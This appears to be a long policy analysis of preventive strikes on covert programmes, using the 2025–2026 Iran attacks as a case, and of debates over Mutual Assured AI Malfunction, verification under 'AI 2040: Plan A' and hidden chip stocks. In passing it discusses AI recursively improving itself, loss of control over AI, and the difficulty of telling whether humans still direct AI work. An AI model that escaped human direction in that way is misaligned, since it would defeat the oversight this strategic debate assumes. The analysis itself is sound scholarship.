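In the earlier example, a warning sign raised the probability of a covert AI project to about 30%. If the project were certain to succeed, an attack would be worthwhile only if the government would lose less than 30% as much by attacking as it would from the project's success. On the same evidence, a government that put the loss from the project's success at 100 would attack if it would lose 20 by attacking, but not if it would lose 40. If the project had only an even chance of success, p would be 15%, and an attack with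 a loss of 20 would no longer be worthwhile.

The attack may also fail because some of the programme's sites are hidden. If h is the chance that the attack stops a real programme, the condition becomes p × h × L > C.

| Chance that the attack stops the programme | Highest cost at which it pays, if p = 30% and L = 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 20% | 6 |

Hidden sites reduce h quickly. If an attacker has to find three sites separately and has an 80% chance of finding each, it has only about a 51% chance of finding all three.

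An attack can also provoke a rival into building a successful programme that it would not otherwise have had. With p at 30%, there is a 70% chance that the rival has no programme that would succeed. If an attack provoked one in ten such rivals in this way, the attacker's expected loss would rise by 7. In the table's third row, that would cut the highest acceptable cost from 15 to 8.

Finally, attacking now has to be better than waiting, as well as better than doing nothing. Suppose an attack always works but brings the government a loss of 20. Attacking at once has an expected gain of 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. If six more months of watching would show whether the danger was real, and the programme could not finish in that time, the government could wait and attack only in the 30% of cases where it was real, for an expected gain of 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24.

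### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that each prefers to fighting. James Fearon explained in 1995 why they may fail to do so even when both understand the facts. One of his explanations is that a state whose power is growing cannot commit to honouring today's bargain once it is stronger.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would settle the dispute for good and cost each side 100. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600 to A and 200 to B. A deal that gave A 650 and B 350 would be better for both.

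Next year, however, a new weapon will give B a 90% chance of winning. B could then gain 0.9 × 900 − 100 = 710 by fighting over the remaining nine years, so it would accept nothing less. That would leave at most 190 for A. Even if B gave up the whole first year's income, A would get no more than 290 by waiting, so A attacks now. B would gladly promise A its 650, but A has no reason to believe B would keep the promise.

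Neither state in this example has to be aggressive, and better intelligence would not help, because both already know everything. The shift in power only has to be large and fast compared with the losses from war.

Real governments cannot foresee such shifts so clearly. *Peaceful Uncertainty* changes the standard model so that states have to estimate future power from their own and their rival's past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but the older models predict too many. A state that is unsure whether its rival will overtake it has less reason to start a costly war to prevent that.

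### Hidden programmes and mistaken wars

A power shift caused by economic growth may be hard to stop without a war, but a weapons programme is a choice that a threat can deter. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, build their model around that choice. A weaker state decides whether to start a programme that would shift the balance of power, and a stronger state decides whether to attack first. The outcome depends on whether the stronger state can see what the weaker one has chosen:

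1. If it can see everything, it attacks whenever a programme begins. The weaker state knows this and never starts one, so there is peace.
2. If it can miss a programme, the weaker state may try to finish one in secret and present the result as a fait accompli.
3. The stronger state knows this, so seeing no programme no longer reassures it fully, and it may attack without conclusive evidence.
4. Some of the states it attacks have no programme, and some of those it spares have one.

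A simplified version gives an idea of how often each error could happen. The weaker state loses 15 if it builds, gains 100 if its programme succeeds and loses 50 if it is attacked. An attack always works, and the stronger state benefits from attacking once the chance that the weaker state has a programme exceeds 20%. A state without a programme never shows signs of one.

Suppose the stronger state detects half of all programmes. If it never attacked without evidence, the weaker state would always build, because building would gain it an average of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 − 15 = 10. The stronger state would then want to attack even when it detected nothing. But if it always did so, building would be pointless, the weaker state would stop, and there would be no reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, both states act at random, with the weaker state building a third of the time and the stronger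 state attacking in 40% of the cases where it detects nothing.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Attack on a real programme | Attack on an innocent state | Hidden programme succeeds | No programme, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 4% | 16% |
| 40% | 23% | 44% | 7% | 26% |
| 50% | 23% | 27% | 10% | 40% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are far too high to describe real international politics, because the stronger state can only attack or accept the risk. It cannot send inspectors, impose sanctions or wait. The pattern still shows that detection need not be perfect to keep the peace. In this example, anything above about 57% is enough. Below that level, better detection reduces mistaken wars but also lets more hidden programmes succeed, because the stronger state attacks less often when it sees nothing.

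Mistaken attacks become more common when states have less to lose by attacking. If an attack is worthwhile at a 10% chance that the rival has a programme, instead of 20%, and the detection rate stays at 50%, attacks on states without programmes rise from 27% of cases to 33%, while attacks on states with them fall from 23% to 13%. The greater threat of attack deters more states from building programmes, so fewer of the suspected states have one.

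Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, a mistaken war of the kind their model predicts.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the campaign ended two days later.

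Before the bombing, inspectors knew a good deal about Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, and the agency had verified all but eight kilograms of it. Uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% that weapons need. Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, estimated that the stockpile would be enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing. The agency knew less about Iran's ability to build a secret plant, because its inspectors had not been inside Iran's centrifuge-making workshops since February 2021.

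American intelligence did not think Iran was using the uranium to make a bomb, as Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had said earlier in 2025 (ABC News, *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump*, 2026). Inspectors and spies therefore agreed that Iran could move quickly towards a weapon, but they had no proof that it had decided to.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. They also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

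By 27 February 2026 IAEA inspectors had returned to 12 undamaged facilities but to none of the bombed ones. The agency aims to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb within a month, but it had not seen any of Iran's stock for more than eight months. Satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. The vehicles might have been moving uranium, or bringing workers to repair or seal the tunnels, and the agency asked to go in and check. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections untenable.

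The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day, although technical talks were due to begin in Vienna the following week. President Donald Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The day before, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said that the agency had no evidence of Iran building a bomb, as Hall and Schneid (2026) note in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*.

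Gabbard said in her written testimony that the 2025 attacks had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). She skipped that passage when she read the statement to senators on 18 March, and said she had been short of time. At the same hearing she acknowledged that Iran had been trying since July 2025 to recover from the damage, according to Štandard's *US intelligence chief sends mixed signals on Iran nuclear programme*. The two statements may be compatible, since Iran could have been clearing rubble without resuming enrichment. Neither supports the claim that Iran could have had a bomb within two weeks. On the public evidence, the war was preventive, although Trump justified it as pre-emptive.

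Inspectors then lost access to most of the undamaged sites as well.

| Date | Where inspectors could go | What they knew about the 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | Declared enrichment plants, but not centrifuge workshops | About 441 kg, nearly all verified |
| February 2026 | 12 undamaged facilities | Neither amount nor location |
| June 2026 | Only the Bushehr power station | Neither amount nor location |
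| November 2026 | Only the Bushehr power station | Neither amount nor location |

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued in June, still gives the figure of 440.9 kilograms, but as an estimate for 13 June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*, reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

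The American government may know more. In December 2026 the head of the CIA said that the United States knew exactly where the uranium was, according to i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026). This could well be true, because spies and satellites can watch a buried store without Iran's permission. But outsiders cannot check the claim, and knowing where the store is does not establish how much uranium is still in it.

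Supporters of the attacks can argue that the aim was to set back Iran's nuclear programme, not to gain certainty about it. In early June 2025 Iran had a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium and working plants that could enrich it the rest of the way. A government might sensibly accept knowing less about such a programme in return for damaging it. The attacks removed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich, and nobody has shown that Iran has built a bomb since.

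The weakness of this argument is that Iran had already done most of the enrichment work. Taking uranium from 60% to 90% needs only a small plant, and the location of one plant is unknown. The attacks reduced uncertainty about what Iran's main plants could produce, but increased it about the uranium and the undeclared work that mattered most for a quick bomb. They may also have changed what Iran wants, since both came when American intelligence thought Iran was not building a weapon, so restraint had not protected it. In the simplified model, an attack always destroys a hidden programme, so a state that expects to be attacked has no reason to build one. If attacks often miss hidden sites, such a state may decide to build anyway.

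New suspicions have since arisen about another site, Pickaxe Mountain. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described fresh alarm about it, and by September 2026 Trump was repeatedly threatening to bomb it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026), American analysts had concluded by July that the bombing was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and that the two countries were stuck between peace and war.

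The war also cost more than a quick raid on a few buildings would have. Oil rose from about $67 a barrel and passed $100 on several days in the first three weeks, after shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was disrupted. Shipping was still disrupted in late August, when *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the fighting was also draining American military stockpiles.

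### AI surveillance and nuclear retaliation

Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Countries that do have them deter attack by hiding some, mainly on submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and computing are weakening this protection. Satellites and underwater microphones collect far more data than human analysts can search, and AI could search it continuously and combine faint signals from different sensors. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that very advanced AI might detect submarines from their wakes or tiny changes in water temperature.

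If a state could find all its rival's weapons, both sides would have more reason to strike first. That state might be tempted to destroy the weapons in a crisis. Its rival, fearing this, might prepare to launch at the first warning or let junior commanders order a launch. A false alarm would then be much more dangerous, even if neither government wanted a war.

But the attacker would need very good information. Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all six is only 53%, and a single survivor could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. To have a 94% chance of sinking them all, the enemy would need a 99% chance against each. These figures assume that the six chances are independent, which they may not be, since a breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet at once and a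 flaw in the enemy's system could let all six survive.

Defenders can also use AI to hide. The Modern War Institute essay proposes underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of missile submarines. If each of the six submarines had nine decoys, an attacker that could not tell which were real would have to follow 60 objects. A defender might also insert false images into satellite feeds or corrupt the data a detection system relies on. Russia and Ukraine have both used large numbers of decoys that look like real weapons to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Fearon's objection about rehearsal applies here too, because an attacker could not learn whether it had been fooled until it struck.

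These countermeasures make a successful disarming strike unlikely, but they do not remove the fear of one. If a rival develops surveillance in secret, a defender cannot easily tell whether its decoys still work. According to the essay, this doubt may encourage arms races and more aggressive spying, but it may also discourage a first strike, because an attacker that cannot trust its picture of the enemy's forces has less to gain by going first. Schelling's arithmetic implies that countries with small arsenals have the most to fear from such a strike.

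### What carries over to covert AI projects

Bombing a covert AI project in a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous than bombing Iran. Suppose a government thinks that an attack has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that such a war would be as bad as letting the rival's project succeed. The expected harm from attacking is then at least 20% of the loss the attack is meant to prevent. If there is a 30% chance that the project is real and would succeed, and a 50% chance that the attack would stop it, the expected benefit is 15% of that loss. The government should hold back, but it would attack if it put the risk of nuclear war at 5%. No intelligence service could measure that risk precisely enough to settle the choice.

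AI projects are also harder to destroy than uranium plants. Bombs can wreck a data centre, but developers can copy a trained model to another country in hours, and the researchers will still know how they built it. An attack would probably delay a project rather than end it. The delay could be useful if chips were scarce, or if the attacker expected to finish first.

The attacker would also struggle to decide when to strike. According to the Modern War Institute essay, neither side is likely to have intelligence good enough to tell when a rival had reached superintelligence. In the earlier calculation, waiting was better than attacking because the government knew that the programme could not finish within six months. A government that cannot rule out success next month does not have that reason to wait.

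In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close rivals are, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself a danger, because it leads developers to neglect safety. He also warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro's logic supports Kreps on openness, since visible programmes are easier to deter. It supports her less on speed, because a faster project leaves less time to detect it.

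Karl Mueller suggests that states could discourage attacks by hardening their AI facilities, hiding them or making them easier to replace. Hiding a facility makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes the project harder to detect, and Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars when projects are hard to detect. A state could instead protect a known data centre with thick walls and spare equipment, without giving its rival more reason for suspicion.

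Cyberattacks and sabotage would cost much less than bombing, especially if the attacker could deny responsibility. Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening such attacks. In the simplified model, lowering the cost of attacks deterred more programmes but also led to more attacks on states that had no programme.

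## Can the threat of sabotage deter a secret AI project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict a standoff over superintelligence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating them through AI, and because every state would expect this, none would attempt such dominance. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the similar Cold War standoff in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not calling for attacks. They think the threat of sabotage will exist anyway and want governments to make it more predictable.

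### How the threat would work

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a rival that controlled a superintelligence could leave other states as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. If the rival lost control, the AI itself could endanger everyone. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would face the commitment problem, because the rival could not bind itself to keep the promise.

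They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. States could respond with increasing force:

1. Spy on the project.
2. Secretly disrupt its work.
3. Openly attack its computers with cyberweapons.
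4. Physically attack its data centres or power supply.
5. Threaten a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states already have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

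To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance how they would escalate. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance. States should also help one another tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, eventually through inspections that use AI.

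### What a government would have to know

To deter a secret AI project, a government has to be able to find it and stop it while sabotage would still work. Each gap in the government's knowledge causes a different problem.

| What the government does not know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether a project exists | A real project succeeds unopposed, or the government attacks a rival that has none |
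| Where the project is | Sabotage hits the wrong facility, and the project continues |
| How near it is to the point of no return | The government attacks too early or too late |

A state considering a covert project will take into account how likely its rival is to stop it. Suppose the state gains 100 if the project succeeds and loses the 10 it has spent if the rival sabotages it. The project is then worth starting unless the chance of being stopped is above 91%. A rival with an 80% chance of success at each of three steps (noticing the project, locating it and acting in time) would stop it only 51% of the time. That would be just enough to deter a state that stood to lose 100 instead of 10, but sabotage confined to the project does not cause so large a loss.

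Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in March 2025 that a state that abandons its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to deter, because the rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and would reveal its intentions if it kept going despite growing pressure. This reply works only if the government making the threat has found the project, because it cannot put pressure on a project it does not know about or learn from the rival's response.

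Uncertainty about a project's progress makes an early attack more likely. A government might estimate that a rival will pass the point of no return in 24 months, and accept a 5% chance of acting too late. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, it can wait 19 months, but if the standard deviation is 12 months, it has to act after four. Acting 15 months earlier removes time in which the project might have failed or the two governments might have reached an agreement.

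### The observability objection

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would not be able to observe rivals' AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold's first concern is that MAIM relies too much on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress, when new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which had cost far less to develop than leading American models.

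Progress could also be too fast for spies to follow. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before any rival understood what had happened in time to interfere. In the fastest scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described, AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days.

The work is also spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing advanced models, some with several sites. He thinks China can watch American laboratories more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because American security is lax and the Chinese state has more freedom to monitor people at home. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which gives outsiders some information.

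Spying can provoke a rival. An agent who can measure a laboratory's progress can often steal its results too, so the laboratory's government may treat the spying as part of the race. Fear of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hide its work and publish false information to look less advanced, which would make modest public results even less reassuring.

Arnold gives examples of a false alarm and a miss. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, which could lead to needless sabotage and retaliation. Or American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory was using a powerful new model design, which could let China gain an overwhelming lead.

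Arnold also fears a spiral of pre-emptive attacks like the one Schelling described. He does not reject MAIM, but he wants governments to agree on clear thresholds for action and to track more signs of progress, including researchers and energy use. He doubts that even a complete list of signs would be enough.

### Replies to the objection

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, frightened states would still consider attacking and would have no agreed warnings or limits.

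This is a good defence of talking to rivals about what would provoke an attack, but a less convincing defence of the threat itself, which gives states a new reason to hide their work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, agrees with critics that threats of disruption may encourage secrecy. Under MAIM a state is supposed to leave its data centres visible and vulnerable, but it will want to only if it trusts its rival not to attack them without good reason.

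Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that it might take only days or weeks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that deterrence depends on there being a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before anyone builds an AI smarter than people.

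Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on an earlier trigger if a recursion would be too late. An earlier trigger would leave more time to act but make false alarms more likely, because ordinary AI research would come closer to setting it off. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. Even a government that knows exactly how many chips a laboratory has would find it hard to tell from outside whether people are still directing the work.

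Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, whereas a laboratory could pass an important research milestone without anyone outside knowing.

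They also say that MAIM does not require the target to know who sabotaged it, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent regardless of who is responsible. This is true if the aim is only to make a project less likely to succeed. But elsewhere they describe early sabotage as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival realises that a failure was sabotage and not an accident, and knows which government was responsible. Otherwise it may blame the wrong country or repair the damage and carry on.

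The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, an example of pre-emption, wrecked known enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to account for the country's most highly enriched uranium. An attack on an AI project might similarly delay it but lead the rival to move its remaining work somewhere harder to find. The attacker would then be less able to judge whether it needed to attack again.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

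In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, the government acts on its judgement of how a rival's research is going.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival is close to dominance |
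| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| What happens if a government waits to be sure | It can still retaliate | It may be too late |
| What is supposed to keep the peace | Weapons that survive an attack | AI projects that stay vulnerable |

The difference matters most when a warning might be false. A country whose nuclear submarines can survive a first strike can wait to find out, but under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to act. Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

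Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear comparison was only meant to help explain the idea. They describe MAIM as a form of pre-emption that needs to last for some years, until states can verify one another's AI work. They also note that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though governments have not always met its theoretical conditions. These are reasonable answers, but they mean the long nuclear peace is weak evidence that MAIM would be stable.

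Mazarr and the other RAND critics also doubted that either side could carry out the threat. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and the critics thought neither country could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. The first state to reach superintelligence might be able to block an attack altogether, so the threat could encourage states to hurry. Even if both governments took the threat seriously, they would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a saboteur does not have to hit every target, because a few data centres or chip suppliers may be essential to a large project.

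Smaller acts of sabotage are easier to carry out but may have little effect. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a state is hard to deter if it thinks nobody will trace an attack to it, although attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. A state may try even an attack that is very unlikely to work if it has almost nothing to lose by trying. The threat of equal damage also might not stop a state that was losing the race, which Mueller compares to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for a queen.

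In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore depends on AI projects staying insecure, although weak security also makes it easier for criminals and foreign spies to steal the projects' models.

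RAND researchers have proposed nearly the reverse. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their AI industries and societies harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing parts of the industry, which could make rivals more afraid of covert projects.

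The two sides disagree partly because they expect AI to develop differently. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others, so no single breakthrough would let one country dominate. If so, a government could miss a secret project for a while and still have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursive self-improvement by AI could produce a sudden lead, in which case a missed project might be decisive.

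### Would governments carry out the threat?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. The first is that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Delaney gives this about a 70% chance. If each of the other two claims were also 70% likely, assuming the claims before it hold, the chance that all three hold would be only about a third.

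Chinese leaders might prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller suggests that they could copy American advances and try to use them better, which would make spying more valuable than sabotage. They might also doubt that the American government could control a superintelligence built by a private company. An American government that overlooked these possibilities might expect an attack that China did not intend to make.

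Rendall and colleagues consider MAIM in light of three dangers of an AI race: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. Efforts to avoid being overtaken can increase the other two dangers. Secret cyberattacks could make a crisis worse, because a government might enter it without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then think they could win.

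There are several reasons to doubt that a superpower would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the rival. It is also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed country for doing research that appears harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

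A government is least likely to have that kind of evidence about a covert project. It would probably have only scattered clues, which its leaders might not believe and its allies might not accept as grounds for an attack. A state that hides its work well might therefore have less to fear from MAIM than one that works openly, even if the hidden project is more dangerous.

### Using the threat to back an agreement

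Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from the threat of force against a state that has broken agreed rules. He would start with milder penalties, such as cutting off chip exports, switching off chips remotely or imposing sanctions, and have a group of states threaten force only in extreme cases. It is usually easier to judge whether a state has broken a written rule than how close it is to superintelligence, but other states still have to discover the breach.

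The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, used a similar idea in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The group offered the newer scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies but can check what the other is doing.

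The threat of attack is meant to stop the United States or China from abandoning their deal and keeping what it has gained. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each side could hold switches that would disable the other's new computers. They could also build new data centres where the other side could easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computers without killing anyone or attacking the other's home territory.

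This avoids much of MAIM's information problem, because both sides know where the declared data centres are, but it does not put a covert project at risk. To deal with covert projects, Plan A relies mainly on the estimate that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI is in large data centres that states could declare, so a project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. The plan also requires companies to publish their research so that nobody can keep a dangerous breakthrough secret, though this would give a covert project everyone else's methods.

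Critics disagree about how reliably inspectors could catch a cheater. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the plan makes cheating costly and easier to see. The scenario considers a secret Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam and explains why it would probably fail. But officials would have to decide whether a gap in the records was a mistake or a sign of a covert project. If inspectors checked 1,000 sites a year and honest errors left unexplained gaps at 2% of them, there would be 20 suspicious cases a year even if nobody was cheating.

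Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the inspection system would be ready in time. By the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary tools do not exist, and important work on them has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Friedman adds that each country would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its computers. If that declaration left out a data centre, later checks of the listed ones would not reveal it.

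A hidden project would also be more dangerous if it needed less computing power. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader expected researchers to find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of computing power, so a small group would be unlikely to find one. If the first reader is right, inspectors could account for nearly every large data centre and still miss a dangerous project that used little hardware.

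The first reader proposed restricting the research and having the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. But both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and each could secretly use it. A third participant pointed out that the deal would last only if each government feared losing control enough to hold back even though the other could cheat unnoticed. That requires a stronger commitment than a deal that inspectors can enforce.

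A stricter agreement could make a small covert project more valuable. If governments dismantled most of the world's chip industry, a project that would be far behind under Plan A might become the most advanced in the world. Its owner would still need factories, robots or weapons to turn an advanced AI into military power, and those would be easier to see than the AI project itself.

Some people worry less about cheating because they think governments frightened enough to accept limits on AI's power would not want a covert project, especially if they expected rivals to attack it once spies found it. Others reply that each government could still gain an advantage by secretly building an AI slightly more powerful than the rules allowed. Greater fear of AI might lead governments to agree on a lower limit but might not remove the temptation to exceed it.

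## How large could a secret AI project be?

Nobody has publicly shown that a covert AI project exists in any country. Supporters of Plan A argue that any such project would be too small to overtake open research, because governments could account for nearly all the world's AI chips. Whether they are right depends on how many chips a state could hide and how much it could do with them.

### The public evidence

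On 8 December 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that a new CIA unit was briefing leading American AI companies on China's AI work. According to Stan's (2026) *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, the briefings cover where China is advancing or struggling and which American technologies its spies are trying to steal. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI as recipients, but the newspaper could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the material was.

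The report suggests that the CIA has secret sources on Chinese AI and considers their information worth sharing. It does not show that the CIA has found a covert project, or that it has searched for one and found nothing. The officials said the briefings were meant to keep American companies ahead, which the CIA would want even if every Chinese laboratory were publicly known. If the head of an American laboratory later warns that China is catching up, he may be repeating what the CIA told him, so he and the CIA should not count as independent sources.

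The CIA's briefings to top AI companies appear to break with a long-standing American policy against giving private companies the foreign trade secrets that spies collect, according to the *Post*, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused American agencies of stealing trade secrets. Chinese laboratories now have a commercial reason to hide their work from American spies, so their secrecy is weaker evidence of a military project than it used to be.

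Other speculation concerns a military complex under construction in south-west Beijing. Satellite images show a 1,500-acre site with holes that may become bunkers for China's leaders, according to The Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing*. Renny Babiarz, a former American imagery analyst, sees signs of several underground facilities. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests the complex could also hide a data centre for developing human-level general AI. A command centre would explain the heavy security, and a nearby lake could supply cooling water and mask some of the heat. Developers also prefer to train a model at one large site, because sending data between distant sites slows the work.

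Webster reports finding no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, though he describes his search as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that China would try to conceal any evidence. It would, but it would do the same at every other guarded building site in the country. A command bunker would need the same holes, tunnels and guards as a hidden data centre, so these features have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely change the probability of a covert project. A new high-voltage power line or a large order of cooling equipment would be more informative, though bunkers need some of both.

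Public AI models are easier to measure. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and supports export controls, says those laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence despite having much less computing power. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

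These figures leave out covert projects and the stronger models that companies keep internal, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than three months. To estimate the most a hidden project could be doing, analysts have to look at its inputs.

### Counting the chips

An estimate can start with chips, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. They judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the best AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. By contrast, Soviet miners could open uranium deposits that American analysts had never heard of.

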